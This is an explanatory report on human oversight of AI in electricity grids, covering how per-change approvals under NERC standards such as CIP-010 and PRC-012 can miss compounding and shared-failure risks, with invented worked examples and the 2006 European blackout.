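# Human oversight of AI in electricity grids: reviewing single changes and tracking system-level risk

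## How a power grid is kept stable, and where people and AI come in

An electricity grid connects power stations to consumers through lines, transformers and switches, and it changes all the time. For example, an operator might open a switch so that a crew can work on a line, an engineer might load new settings into a protective device, or a developer might connect a solar plant or a data centre. Grid companies and regulators oversee such changes mainly by approving them one at a time. Is a grid safe if someone has approved every change to it?

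Large blackouts are rare, so reviewing single changes evidently works most of the time, partly because engineers have built much whole-grid checking into their approvals. But a reviewer judges each change against a model of the grid at one moment, and the grid that later has to withstand a storm contains many other changes. Where the model and the later grid can differ depends on physics, how fast different parts of the grid react, and who approves which changes.

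### Frequency, voltage and line limits

Large grids run on alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Its frequency is the number of full cycles per second, measured in hertz. Rotating machines still generate most of the electricity. In the United States, they are designed to run at 60 hertz, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. European grids run at 50 hertz.

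The wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. When a power station fails, the remaining machines make up the missing energy out of their own rotation. They slow down, and the frequency falls. Engineers estimate the initial rate of fall as

f₀ × ΔP / 2H

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost share of generation, and H is the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply their rated output from stored motion alone. Take a 60-hertz grid with an H of 4 seconds that loses a plant supplying 2% of its power. The frequency starts to drop at 0.15 hertz per second. If nothing reacted and the rate held, it would be half a hertz low in a little over three seconds, which is roughly the depth at which many North American grids begin to disconnect customers automatically.

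Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies by location, so one region can run high while another runs low. Operators commonly keep transmission voltage within about 5% of its nominal value, so a 345-kilovolt line should stay between roughly 328 and 362 kilovolts. Headroom is the distance between the grid's present state and a limit it must not cross. A line at 358 kilovolts has about 4 kilovolts of headroom.

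Voltage depends mostly on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work. Motors and transformers build up and release magnetic fields in every cycle, which makes the current lag behind the voltage, so some of the power just moves back and forth. A shortage of reactive power lowers the local voltage, and a surplus raises it. A factory that draws 100 megawatts of useful power at a power factor of 0.95 (the ratio of useful power to the total the wires carry) also draws about 33 megavars of reactive power. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so an ample supply at the other end of the country does little to fix a local shortage.

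Each line also has a limit on how much power it can carry, because current heats the metal, which expands and makes the line sag towards the trees. That limit might be 1,000 megawatts on an ordinary day, but it changes with the weather. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that hot, stagnant air reduces a line's capacity and cool or windy conditions raise it, but that operators have traditionally used fixed, cautious ratings.

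Operators then hold the grid well inside these limits, because equipment fails without warning. Under the N-1 criterion, the grid must stay within limits after the loss of any single component. For example, if two parallel lines feed a city and each has a limit of 1,000 megawatts, together they may carry only 1,000 megawatts rather than 2,000, because if one line fails, the whole flow shifts to the other. Without this spare capacity, one loss can start a cascade, a sequence of failures in which each one overloads or disconnects further equipment.

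Control rooms test the criterion by simulation, typically every few minutes. The software removes each important component in turn from a model of the present grid and calculates the resulting flows and voltages. This checks the whole network and is the best reason to expect that approved actions will together keep the grid safe. Planners also study some double losses, such as two circuits on the same tower, but a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a fault such as the same software or setting, can remove more equipment than the criterion provides for. The calculations also take time. At ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, one security calculation takes so much computation that staff have to limit the scope of their real-time studies, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

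### Who or what reacts, and how fast

Protection relays react first. A relay measures current and voltage and signals a circuit breaker to open when the readings match the pattern of a fault. Together, they usually disconnect a short-circuited transmission line in about a tenth of a second or less.

Over the next few seconds, automatic controls compensate for the imbalance. Turbine governors let in more steam or water as the frequency falls, and voltage regulators adjust the generators' reactive power output. A central computer sends corrected targets to selected power stations every few seconds until the frequency returns to normal.

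Operators work over minutes. They start reserve plants, reroute power, switch equipment that raises or lowers voltage and, as a last resort, disconnect customers. After an unexpected loss, they must return the grid to a state that could survive another, commonly within about half an hour. Planners work over months and years. They decide which lines to build and study how a new plant will affect the grid, and protection engineers use similar studies to work out how the relays should behave.

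Almost everything in the two fastest layers is ordinary automation, which follows rules and formulas that engineers wrote and tuned by hand. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, quotes a US statute that counts as AI any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. A good deal of old control equipment would fit that definition. To separate AI from ordinary automation more clearly, "AI" here means software whose behaviour comes from training on data.

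These speeds also determine where people can intervene. A relay trips in milliseconds, too fast for anyone to approve. It follows a setting that an engineer approved, perhaps years earlier and for a grid that has since changed. In the fast layers, people therefore exercise judgement almost entirely by reviewing settings and software.

### Three kinds of change and who approves them

Approval means something different for a switching action than for a software update or a power station, and different people give it.

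| Kind of change | Examples | Who usually approves it | Time for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating action | Opening a line for maintenance; raising a plant's output | The control-room operator; for planned outages, also the outage planners of the regional grid operator | Minutes, or days to months for planned work |
| Update to software, settings or an AI model | New relay settings; a retrained demand forecast | The utility's engineers and IT staff; for a bought product, the vendor releases the update and the utility accepts it | Days to months |
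| New plant or large load | A solar farm; a data centre | The grid company or regional operator, after a connection study and under rules that regulators set | Months to years |

Operating actions are based on the most current information, because live measurements keep the operator's model of the grid up to date. Updates are harder to judge because nothing visible happens to the grid when an engineer loads a new setting, and its effect may stay hidden until a disturbance triggers it.

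AI models also raise the question of who tested them. Stewart and colleagues describe utilities that build their own models, utilities that buy tools with built-in models, and AI built into devices at the edge of the grid, such as smart meters. Large utilities can try out several products on their own test systems. Smaller ones often lack the bargaining power to ask a supplier for changes, so when they approve an update they may be mostly trusting the vendor. Frequent retraining adds to the difficulty because mandatory North American security standards require controlled change management for systems with access to critical grid equipment. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) warns that operators may struggle to meet this requirement with models that suppliers update often.

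New plants and loads get the longest review. According to CSIS, the median time in the United States from a connection request to commercial operation has grown to about five years, and the grid around the site changes in the meantime. Large computing loads are the newest of these. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator of interstate transmission, directed the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, to file mandatory standards for them. *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports the order and describes sudden drops and oscillations in such loads that happen within seconds and leave little room to respond in real time. If operators cannot respond in time, protection has to come from requirements that apply before the site connects.

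By mid-October NERC had draft rules, though its board and federal regulators still had to approve them. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the rules would apply to computational loads of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. A threshold like this applies to each site separately. Unless the final rules count neighbouring sites together, nine data centres of 45 megawatts each would all fall below it while drawing 405 megawatts in total.

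### What human oversight means

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using that system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system and intervene when needed. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so an approval step that never changes an outcome contributes nothing, even if it is fully documented.

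People can oversee actions on a grid before, during or after they happen. An operator may have to confirm a switching order before it is carried out. Operators also supervise automated systems as they run, such as the automatic dispatch of power stations, and can intervene. After a disturbance, people can audit the records and correct the settings or procedures that caused it. A relay acts too fast for anyone to intervene, so people can only approve its settings beforehand and audit its operation later. If a congested line will overload in twenty minutes, however, an operator has time to consider a recommendation and refuse it.

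According to Gaube and colleagues, the human overseer also needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. Badly designed arrangements make people responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control. An operator with thirty seconds to accept or reject a plan that adjusts forty power stations is formally in charge, but can learn little about the plan in that time.

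In per-change review, reviewers approve or reject each action, update or connection separately, judging it mainly by its own effect. System-level risk is the probability and size of failures of the whole grid, which depend on how its parts and changes combine. A per-change review can account for the whole grid, as the N-1 simulations do for operating actions. But the model used in the review may omit something, such as a connection that another office approved last week or the fact that three hundred devices run the same new software. The combined risk can then rise even if every reviewer assesses their own change carefully and correctly.

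Gaube and colleagues distinguish systemic oversight from the real-time correction of single outputs, and add a compliance layer for regulatory and contractual duties. In systemic oversight, people watch how an AI system performs over many tasks and then retrain it, redesign it or reorganise the work around it. This should catch a forecasting model that grows less accurate as the grid changes. But it could still miss system-level risks, because people are observing one AI system and its task rather than the whole grid. For example, two models run by different companies could each perform well while their recommendations load the same line at the same hour.

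### What AI does on grids in 2026

Most of the AI that grid operators regularly use makes predictions. ERCOT has two tools that forecast the charge held in the grid's batteries and the demand of large flexible loads, up to two hours ahead in five-minute steps and up to a week ahead in hourly steps. At the time of its 2025 review, it was also developing a tool to find errors behind odd market prices, some of which had gone unnoticed for more than six months. The review described real-time help for operators only as a potential use. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might one day suggest adjustments or recommend emergency steps such as disconnecting customers, but ERCOT says their weaknesses include a lack of safety guardrails and poor adaptation to physical principles.

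PJM, which coordinates the grid across all or part of thirteen eastern US states and the District of Columbia, uses AI in processing applications to connect to the grid. HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project, checks application documents for items such as proof that a developer controls the proposed site. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, says such tools can also help with other jobs, including outage planning, forecasting and operator training, but adds, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid".

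In an International Energy Agency (IEA) survey cited by CSIS, 70% of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning and 54% for grid development, but only 23% for daily operations. Daily operations included load forecasting, so the share using AI in switching decisions is presumably smaller still. The respondents preferred advisory roles for software. CIGRE's working group on *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, an international team of power engineers, had earlier surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries in 2022 and 2023. The group then chose five applications by maturity and interest: renewable forecasting, security assessment, alarm handling and reporting, visual inspection, and the management of congested lines. Several of these could advise an operator during a shift, and none requires the software to act alone.

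The pace of change is harder to judge. In August 2026 the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, described AI as moving rapidly from pilots to real-world deployment. EPRI (2026) was announcing an initiative to assess such deployments, so it had some reason to stress the pace. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports an IEA finding that deployment in the energy industry remains slow and fragmented, held back by missing skills, scattered data, security concerns and weak policy support. Both can be true if many companies are starting to deploy AI and few have finished. EPRI's planned framework includes levels of autonomy, which suggests its members expect to need them.

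The more ambitious systems are still in development or on trial. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are building AI tools to help operators through storms, wildfires and attacks, and will test them in the laboratory's own operations centre, AZoM reports. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is paying for further tools. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) lists an "agentic grid engine" from EPRI among the projects; an agent here is software that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. Larson also relays a laboratory scientist's claim that AI can cut connection studies from months to minutes. ERCOT is also working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning, according to *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026), an article on connection planning. Faster studies would let planners examine many more combinations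 of projects, or just approve single projects faster.

AI that acts on the transmission grid without a person therefore appears to be rare. The closest existing uses are in fault handling, where operators already use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults, according to RAND, the US research institute. Automatic isolation is best known from local distribution networks, where a mistake usually cuts power to a district rather than a region. ENTSO-E (2025), the European association of transmission operators, asked the European Commission for mechanisms to guarantee that AI supports human operators and does not displace oversight. Stewart and colleagues would make the degree of automation depend on the consequences. Customer energy reports can tolerate more of it, while something like autonomous protection may need a fallback and conditions for manual control.

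The evidence that such uses of AI are rare is limited, though, because it comes from surveys and from what operators choose to publish. There is no general count. Mondaq found that by August 2026 no US state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations, and only Arizona had opened a formal inquiry into its use. RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system.

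AI can affect the grid's physical state even when it only advises operators. CSIS describes AI tools that calculate line limits from local weather data, so that operators can raise a limit when conditions permit. The operator still approves each transfer of power. But if the model overestimates the wind cooling one stretch of line, the calculated limit will be too high, and every transfer the operator approves using that limit will depend on the same error.

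## Worked example: how approved changes add up to a system risk

A series of approved changes can use up the headroom on a line even if engineers calculate every limit correctly. The line, the changes and all the probabilities in the following example are invented. The arithmetic is the same whether a person, ordinary automation or an AI system proposes the changes.

### Twelve changes on one line

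Suppose planners forecast that a transmission line would be loaded to 70% of its rating after the worst single outage, which is the loss of the other component that would push the most power onto it. The line comfortably meets the N-1 criterion. A change passes review if it raises this post-outage loading by less than 3% of its current value and keeps it below 100% of the rating.

Over the next few years, twelve changes come in. Some are solar farms, one is a data centre, and a few are new switching plans. Each raises the loading by 2.5% of its present value, so each one passes. The increases compound, because every reviewer starts from the level that the previous change left behind:

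70% × 1.025¹² = 94.1%

No reviewer has made a mistake, and the forecast is still below the limit, but the headroom has shrunk from 30 percentage points to just under 6.

Whether 6 points are enough depends on how accurate the forecast is. Weather, demand and the mix of running power stations will make the true loading differ from it. This example assumes that the error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5% of the forecast. After eleven changes the forecast is 91.8%, so one standard deviation is 4.6 points and the limit is 8.2 points away. That is 1.8 standard deviations, which gives about a 3.8% chance of an overload. After twelve changes the limit is 1.2 standard deviations away, and the chance rises to about 11%.

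| Changes approved | Forecast loading after the outage | Distance to the limit, in standard deviations | Chance of overload if the outage happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 8.6 | Negligible |
| 6 | 81.2% | 4.6 | About 2 in a million |
| 9 | 87.4% | 2.9 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 2.3 | 1.0% |
| 11 | 91.8% | 1.8 | 3.8% |
| 12 | 94.1% | 1.2 | 11% |
| 14 | 98.9% | 0.2 | 41% |

Equal changes therefore add very different amounts of risk. The twelfth adds about 7 percentage points, nearly twice as much as the first eleven combined, although it looks the same as the others on paper. The rule would allow two more changes, raising the chance of an overload to 41%, before rejecting the fifteenth.

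These figures apply only if the outage happens. If it happens once every two years under the forecast conditions, an overload would occur about once in 53 years with eleven changes in place and once in 19 years with twelve. An overload does not always cause a blackout, because operators can often reduce the flow before any equipment trips.

The percentages depend heavily on the assumed forecast error. With a standard deviation of 2%, the chance of an overload after twelve changes would be about 0.1%, and with 10% it would be about 27%. In each case, though, a change of the same size adds far more risk at the end of the series than at the beginning.

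Models of whole grids show a similar pattern. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) examines how cascades become more likely as loading rises. One of its models has 1,000 identical components with random loads, and when one fails, all the others take on a little extra load. At an average load of 60% of the failure level, each failure causes about 0.5 further failures on average, so cascades die out. At 80%, each failure causes about one more. At 90%, it causes about two, and the chance that all 1,000 components fail is 80%.

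That model ignores timing and treats all components as alike. But a more realistic simulation of a European grid, with 1,000 connection points, also had a critical loading at which average blackout size rose sharply. Another model that Dobson and colleagues reviewed showed a more gradual rise, so a real grid may not have such a clear threshold. These models all represent ordinary equipment, without AI.

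### Combinations of changes

The twelve changes at least all affect a number that somebody calculates. Other changes are dangerous only in combination. For example, an engineer might lower the current at which a relay trips while an outage planner in another office approves work that will push more current through the same line.

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of changes. Among n changes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 40 changes form 780 pairs. Suppose that one pair in 1,000 is hazardous, independently of the others. This rate is also invented. The chance that all 780 pairs are harmless is then 0.999⁷⁸⁰, or about 46%, so the chance of at least one hazardous pair is about 54%. If AI tools helped the same offices process 80 changes instead of 40, there would be 3,160 pairs, and the chance of at least one hazardous pair would be about 96%.

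Real hazards are unlikely to be independent. Changes at opposite ends of a country rarely interact, while one badly chosen relay setting might be hazardous in combination with ten different outages. If hazards cluster like this, the same average rate gives a lower chance of at least one hazard but a higher chance of several at once. The count of pairs also leaves out larger combinations, and 40 changes form 9,880 groups of three.

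Reviewers can cover all 780 pairs without studying each one separately if they test each change on a model that already contains the earlier ones. For the fortieth change, one calculation covers its pairings with the other 39. Reviewers miss hazardous pairs when the model lacks an earlier change or doesn't represent how two changes interact.

Something like this happened without AI on 4 November 2006, when the grid of continental Europe split into three parts and more than 15 million households lost power. UCTE was then the association of the region's transmission operators, and its *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* describes decisions by people and the actions of ordinary relays.

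The German operator E.ON Netz had agreed to switch off a double-circuit 380-kilovolt line so that a new ship could travel down the river Ems to the sea. It had done the same several times before. The neighbouring operators had checked the plan for 1 a.m. on 5 November, but the shipyard then asked to move it three hours earlier, to 10 p.m. on 4 November. E.ON Netz agreed, left the outage out of the forecast it sent to other operators for their studies, and told its two neighbours about the new time only at 7 p.m. that evening. They checked again and found that their own grids would be highly loaded but secure.

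Switching off the line moved more than 600 megawatts onto another line, between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf. The protection on that line would trip at 3,000 amperes at E.ON Netz's end, but at 2,100 at the end belonging to the neighbouring operator, RWE. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers didn't know about the lower setting, although RWE said it had supplied the value years earlier. Construction work at a third substation was also restricting flows from east to west. Around 10 p.m., routine changes in cross-border exchanges and in the output of three power stations added roughly another 100 megawatts to the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line.

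At the Landesbergen substation, the dispatchers then connected two busbars, the heavy conductors that join the lines. They expected this to reduce the current by about 80 amperes, but UCTE's later simulations showed that it raised the current by 67 amperes, about 3% of the trip setting at the far end. The line tripped and the cascade began.

UCTE does not count this last step as a cause, because the grid was already violating the N-1 criterion. Losing either of two other lines would have tripped the same line. E.ON Netz had also judged the outage safe from experience, without running a simulation, even though its own rules required a check of the criterion. Because that review was not done properly, the event is only partly evidence about per-change review. The neighbours did run their calculations, but RWE's left out possible failures inside E.ON Netz's grid, and no common rule specified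 how much of a neighbour's grid such a study had to cover.

### Failures that components share

A reviewer may accept a risk because a backup exists. Suppose two controllers can each keep the voltage at a substation within limits, and each fails once in 100 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). However, a common-cause failure disables both at once.

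The beta-factor model is a simple way to include this. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components together, and that the rest are independent. If each of the two controllers fails with probability q, then

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.01 and β = 10%, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about once in 930 demands. The pair fails almost eleven times as often as it would if failures were independent, and nearly all of that probability comes from the shared part. Adding more copies of the same controller hardly helps. Three controllers would fail together once in a million demands if their failures were independent, but with 10% shared failures they would still fail together about once in 1,000.

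Field data suggest that 10% is not a pessimistic assumption. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed a β of 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and similar safety equipment, compared with the 5% to 7% previously used in an industry handbook. In the two-controller example, raising β from 5% to 20% increases the frequency of joint failure from about once in 1,700 demands to once in 480. The results varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups.

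This was ordinary equipment, and β may be much higher for faults in software. Two controllers that run the same program on the same measurements will usually make the same mistake, and so will two copies of a trained AI model. If every failure came from the program, β would be close to 100% and the backup would be nearly useless.

An update can therefore improve every component and still make the system less safe. Suppose the two controllers at first run different programs and fail independently. A vendor then offers one better program for both. It halves each controller's failure rate to once in 200 demands, but half of the remaining failures now affect both controllers at once. A reviewer who looks at either controller alone sees only the improvement, but both now fail together about once in 400 demands, 25 times as often as before.

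Wrongly assuming independence can also hide the risk of cascades. Dobson and colleagues point out that standard analyses that treat failures as independent make very large blackouts look so improbable that their risk seems negligible. In North American records from 1984 to 1998, the probability of a blackout fell much more slowly with size than those analyses predict.

### Four conditions for relying on single reviews

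Approved changes cannot add up to more than an agreed level of total risk if the grid starts below that level and reviewers reject every change that would take the grid above it. In the invented case, reviewers applying a 5% limit on the chance of overload would have rejected the twelfth change, even though it was no bigger than the first.

Per-change review is enough if four conditions hold. Reviewers must test each change against a limit on total system risk, use an adequate model of the grid, include concurrent changes, and count shared failures.

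The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) comes close to testing total risk. It covers changes to the conditions under which a plant holds its licence, and one of its measures is the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core. If a change would raise that frequency by between one in a million and one in 100,000 per reactor-year, the plant's owner must reasonably show that the total stays below one in 10,000. Larger increases are normally not allowed.

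However, NRC will consider a change that increases the risk by less than one in a million even if nobody has calculated the total. This resembles the 3% rule in the invented case, because a hundred such increases could add almost one in 10,000. NRC reduces this danger by requiring the risk model to reflect earlier changes. It also expects owners to focus on lowering the risk if there are signs that the total is already well above one in 10,000.

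Such a limit is harder to set for a grid than for a reactor, which usually has one operator and a clearly defined accident to avoid. A grid has many owners, and its failures range from one street losing power to a continent-wide blackout, so someone would have to decide how to weigh small, frequent blackouts against huge, rare ones. The N-1 criterion doesn't require this judgment because it is pass-or-fail, but a line forecast to be at 94% of its rating passes just as one at 70% does. A limit on total risk also means turning away the twelfth applicant because the first eleven used up the allowance. A cumulative limit, measured from a fixed reference state, would at least make such refusals foreseeable.

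The model used to estimate risk is also uncertain. NRC distinguishes uncertainty about the model's numbers, uncertainty about its form, and uncertainty about its completeness, which covers risks that nobody has analysed. The size of these unanalysed risks is difficult or impossible to determine, and NRC gives the example of how well an organisation performs. Operators also keep the grid away from its limits, so measurements from normal days are little help in checking whether a grid model is accurate near them. The grid itself changes without anyone's approval as demand grows and equipment ages, so a line can cross a risk limit years after its last review, when there is no new application to reject.

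Reviewers can miss the combined risk of changes that different offices are considering at the same time. Suppose ten of the twelve changes are in place and two offices receive the last two in the same week. Each office assesses its own change against the existing grid, calculates a 3.8% chance of overload and approves it under the 5% limit. Together, the two changes bring the chance to 11%. The offices could avoid this by sharing one list of pending changes and deciding in sequence. For new plants, however, the list can cover years of applications, and developers abandon some of their projects. A study that includes every project overstates future loading, while one that includes only the certain ones probably understates it.

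Shared failures are difficult to count because they depend on what components have in common, which a reviewer looking at one component may not know. The NRC tells plant owners to ask whether a change introduces a new common cause, makes simultaneous failures more likely, creates a new link between components or weakens an existing defence. It asks for this judgement in addition to the calculated risk because the model includes only some types of common-cause failure. A plant's owner can inspect all of its own equipment, but on a grid the same inverter or relay software may run at hundreds of sites that belong to different companies. β is just as hard to estimate. Hauge and colleagues needed discussions with operating staff and thousands of maintenance notifications to estimate it for equipment with years of service, and a newly released software version has no such history.

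## North American grid standards and the review of changes

Companies that own or run the high-voltage grid in the United States must follow NERC's reliability standards, and much of Canada applies them too. NERC wrote the standards discussed here for ordinary equipment and software. They apply to an AI model only when it runs on a system or does a job they already cover.

Suppose a transmission company's control room uses a trained model that recommends switching. When a line is close to its limit, the model might propose connecting two busbars at a substation to shift some of the power onto other lines. An operator reads the proposal and decides whether to carry it out. Every three months, the vendor delivers a new version of the model, retrained on recent data.

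### Installing a new version under CIP-010

NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards cover computer systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. Companies rank these systems by impact, and CIP-010, the standard on configuration changes, applies to those ranked high or medium. The main systems of a large control centre normally rank high. A company could argue that a model that gives switching advice isn't one of these systems, because operators can manage without the advice for 15 minutes. But CIP-010 also covers other computers inside the same protected network, so a model that runs there would usually fall under it anyway. It might not cover a model that the vendor hosts elsewhere and that only sends suggestions to a separate screen.

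The version in force is CIP-010-4. NERC's *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments* (2024), a marked-up draft of the next version, shows the old requirements beside the new ones. Under the old ones, the company keeps a baseline configuration for each system or group of systems. This record lists the operating system, any commercial or open-source software, any custom software, the open network ports and the security patches. When a new version of the model arrives, the company works through six steps:

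1. It checks that the software comes from the genuine vendor and that nobody has altered it, if the vendor provides a way to do so.
2. Someone with the authority to do so approves the change, and the company documents it.
3. Engineers work out which of the required security controls the change could affect, such as password rules, event logs or malware protection.
4. On high-impact systems, they first test the change where this is technically feasible, and record how the test environment differed from the live one.
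5. After installation, they verify that the security controls still work.
6. They update the baseline within 30 days.

The company must also check its high-impact systems for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

CIP-010 is a security standard meant to prevent and detect unauthorised changes. Its steps would make it harder for an attacker to get a tampered model into a control room. They also leave a dated record of what the company installed, which investigators would need after a disturbance.

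But none of the steps would reveal that a genuine new version gives worse advice. Suppose that when flows from east to west are heavy, the retrained model recommends connecting two busbars even though this would raise the current on a loaded line, the same mistake the Landesbergen dispatchers made in 2006. The file would still come from the right vendor, the ports and passwords would work as before, and the company could complete every step correctly. CIP-010 doesn't require anyone to measure the quality of the recommendations or compare them with the previous version's, though a careful company would choose to do both.

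Retraining may not even count as a change. If the vendor ships a new release of the program, the version number in the baseline changes and the steps apply. But a trained model consists largely of numerical weights, which a program can read from a file like any other data. If only that file changes, the recommendations can differ while the software and its version number stay the same. The baseline items don't mention weights or training data, so two companies could reasonably treat the same update differently.

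### What the next version of CIP-010 changes

FERC approved CIP-010-5 in March 2026, in a package of 11 revised standards. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) explains that the package lets companies use virtual machines, which are software versions of physical computers that can share the same hardware. The new standards become mandatory on 1 July 2028, the start of the first calendar quarter at least 24 months after the order took effect in late May 2026. Companies may switch earlier, at 6, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect, so the first could switch in late November 2026.

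| | CIP-010-4 (in force) | CIP-010-5 (approved) |
|---|---|---|
| Record of each system | Baseline with five kinds of item | No baseline |
| Changes that need approval | Any departure from the baseline | Changes that alter how a cyber security control behaves, as the company defines them |
| Check after the change | Required security controls still work | Altered security controls still work |
| Quality of an AI model's recommendations | No requirement | No requirement |

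The second row matters most for the switching model. NERC's approved text, *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments*, lists software updates among the changes that may alter a security control, but leaves it to the company to define which ones do. A retrained model that gives different advice but does not affect any password rule or log may therefore need no approval under the standard.

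One approval can also cover many changes. NERC accepts records that authorise a system to make changes automatically as evidence that a company has authorised those changes. It also accepts automatic checks as evidence that the security controls still work. This suits ordinary automation, such as software that starts new virtual machines during the day, because nobody could usefully approve each machine. If a company used the same arrangement to retrain and install an AI model, a person might approve the process once and never look at the individual versions.

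Virtual machines also make shared faults more likely, because a company can start dozens of them from a single parent image, and an error in the image reaches every copy. In its technical rationale for the new version, NERC (2024) accepts that shared infrastructure raises the need for change management, and the approved text lists updates to parent images as an example of a change that may need approval. Reviewing the image once is arguably better than reviewing thirty machines separately, because the reviewer looks directly at what the machines share, but the review still concerns the image's security controls.

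FERC objected mainly to the phrase "per system capability", which limits some of the requirements in the package. If a device cannot do what such a requirement demands, the company is excused and chooses an equally effective alternative itself. NERC's example is a "black box" device that its owner can barely configure, and some AI products that utilities buy might fit that description. FERC worried that companies would grant themselves exceptions without telling anyone. It ordered NERC to write criteria for using the exception, make companies report each use, and send FERC combined figures each year. NERC does not have to approve individual exceptions. The yearly figures could show whether hundreds of companies are relying on the same kind of exception, which no single company could see from its own records.

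### If the model operates the switches itself

If the company lets the model open and close circuit breakers without an operator, PRC-012, NERC's standard on remedial action schemes, may apply. Such a scheme automatically detects predetermined conditions on the grid and takes corrective action, such as shutting down a generator, disconnecting customers or rerouting power. For example, if two of the three lines from a power station trip, a scheme might shut down one generator within a fraction of a second so that the third line doesn't overload. The familiar schemes are ordinary automation with fixed logic.

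NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) gives the purpose of PRC-012 as ensuring that remedial action schemes don't introduce unintentional or unacceptable risks to the grid. The standard is much closer to a review of system-level risk than CIP-010 is. FERC's *Order No. 837* (2017) approved the current version, PRC-012-2.

Before a new or functionally modified scheme enters service, its owner must send a description of it to the reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide region. The coordinator has four full calendar months to review the scheme, unless the two agree on another timetable. It checks, among other things, whether the scheme could interact badly with other schemes or with protection and control equipment. The owner must fix any problems found in the review before the coordinator will approve the scheme. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2015), a draft that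 includes its rationale, argues that having the coordinator do the review reduces conflicts of interest, because owners and planners may have business ties. The coordinator can ask regional technical groups for help but remains responsible for the review.

Interactions deserve this attention because two schemes that each work well alone can cause problems when they act together. Suppose two companies each have a scheme that shuts down 600 megawatts of generation when the same line is about to overload. Either scheme alone would relieve the line. If both react to the same outage, the grid loses 1,200 megawatts, and the frequency falls about twice as fast as either company planned for.

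After a scheme enters service, a planning coordinator must evaluate it again at least once every five years. The coordinator checks whether the scheme still deals with the conditions it was built for, whether it still avoids harmful interactions, and what would happen if one of its components malfunctioned or failed. This evaluation catches changes that nobody submitted as changes to the scheme, such as a new power station nearby. Owners must also analyse each operation of a scheme, and each failure to operate, within 120 days. They test most schemes at least every six years. Schemes that could not cause a cascade or a collapse have lighter requirements.

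A model that is retrained every three months fits badly into this process. PRC-012 treats a change to a scheme's logic as a functional modification unless it only corrects an existing error, so retraining would probably require a new review. The vendor would deliver eight versions in two years, but a coordinator that reviewed them one at a time and took the full four months for each would finish only six. The company would have to retrain less often, agree on faster reviews or keep the same version in service for years. If it classed retraining as the correction of errors, 20 versions could go into service between one five-yearly evaluation and the next.

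Trained models raise two further difficulties. Engineers can list the conditions that trigger a conventional scheme and test the combinations that matter, but a model that responds to thousands of measurements has no such list. Reviewers can therefore test only a sample of situations and may miss the harmful interaction. It is also debatable whether a model detects "predetermined" conditions, because nobody wrote them down. A regulator would probably still want PRC-012 to apply, but the definition was drafted for fixed logic.

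A fault in shared software could also get past the review. A scheme with two identical controllers can pass a test of single component failures even though a fault in their common program would disable both. A coordinator may well ask about this, but the test doesn't require it.

PRC-012 doesn't apply to the switching model as long as an operator confirms each action. NERC has good reason to draw the line there, because the operator can reject a bad recommendation, a check that an automatic scheme lacks. But the distinction may matter less in practice. If an operator accepted 99 out of 100 recommendations without checking them, the model would affect the grid almost as much as an automatic scheme, yet no coordinator would have reviewed how it interacts with anything else on the grid.

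### The whole grid, every half hour and every day

In addition to its rules on single changes, NERC requires operators to assess the grid as a whole. These assessments cover the effects of a change even if its approval was careless.

The standards TOP-001 and IRO-008 require each transmission operator and each reliability coordinator to ensure that a real-time assessment of its area takes place at least every 30 minutes. An assessment starts from live data on demand, power station output, outages and exchanges with neighbouring grids. It checks whether flows and voltages are within their limits, and uses N-1 simulations to check whether they would stay there after a failure. If the grid is beyond a limit, or a failure would push it there, the operator must act on a plan to bring it back within limits.

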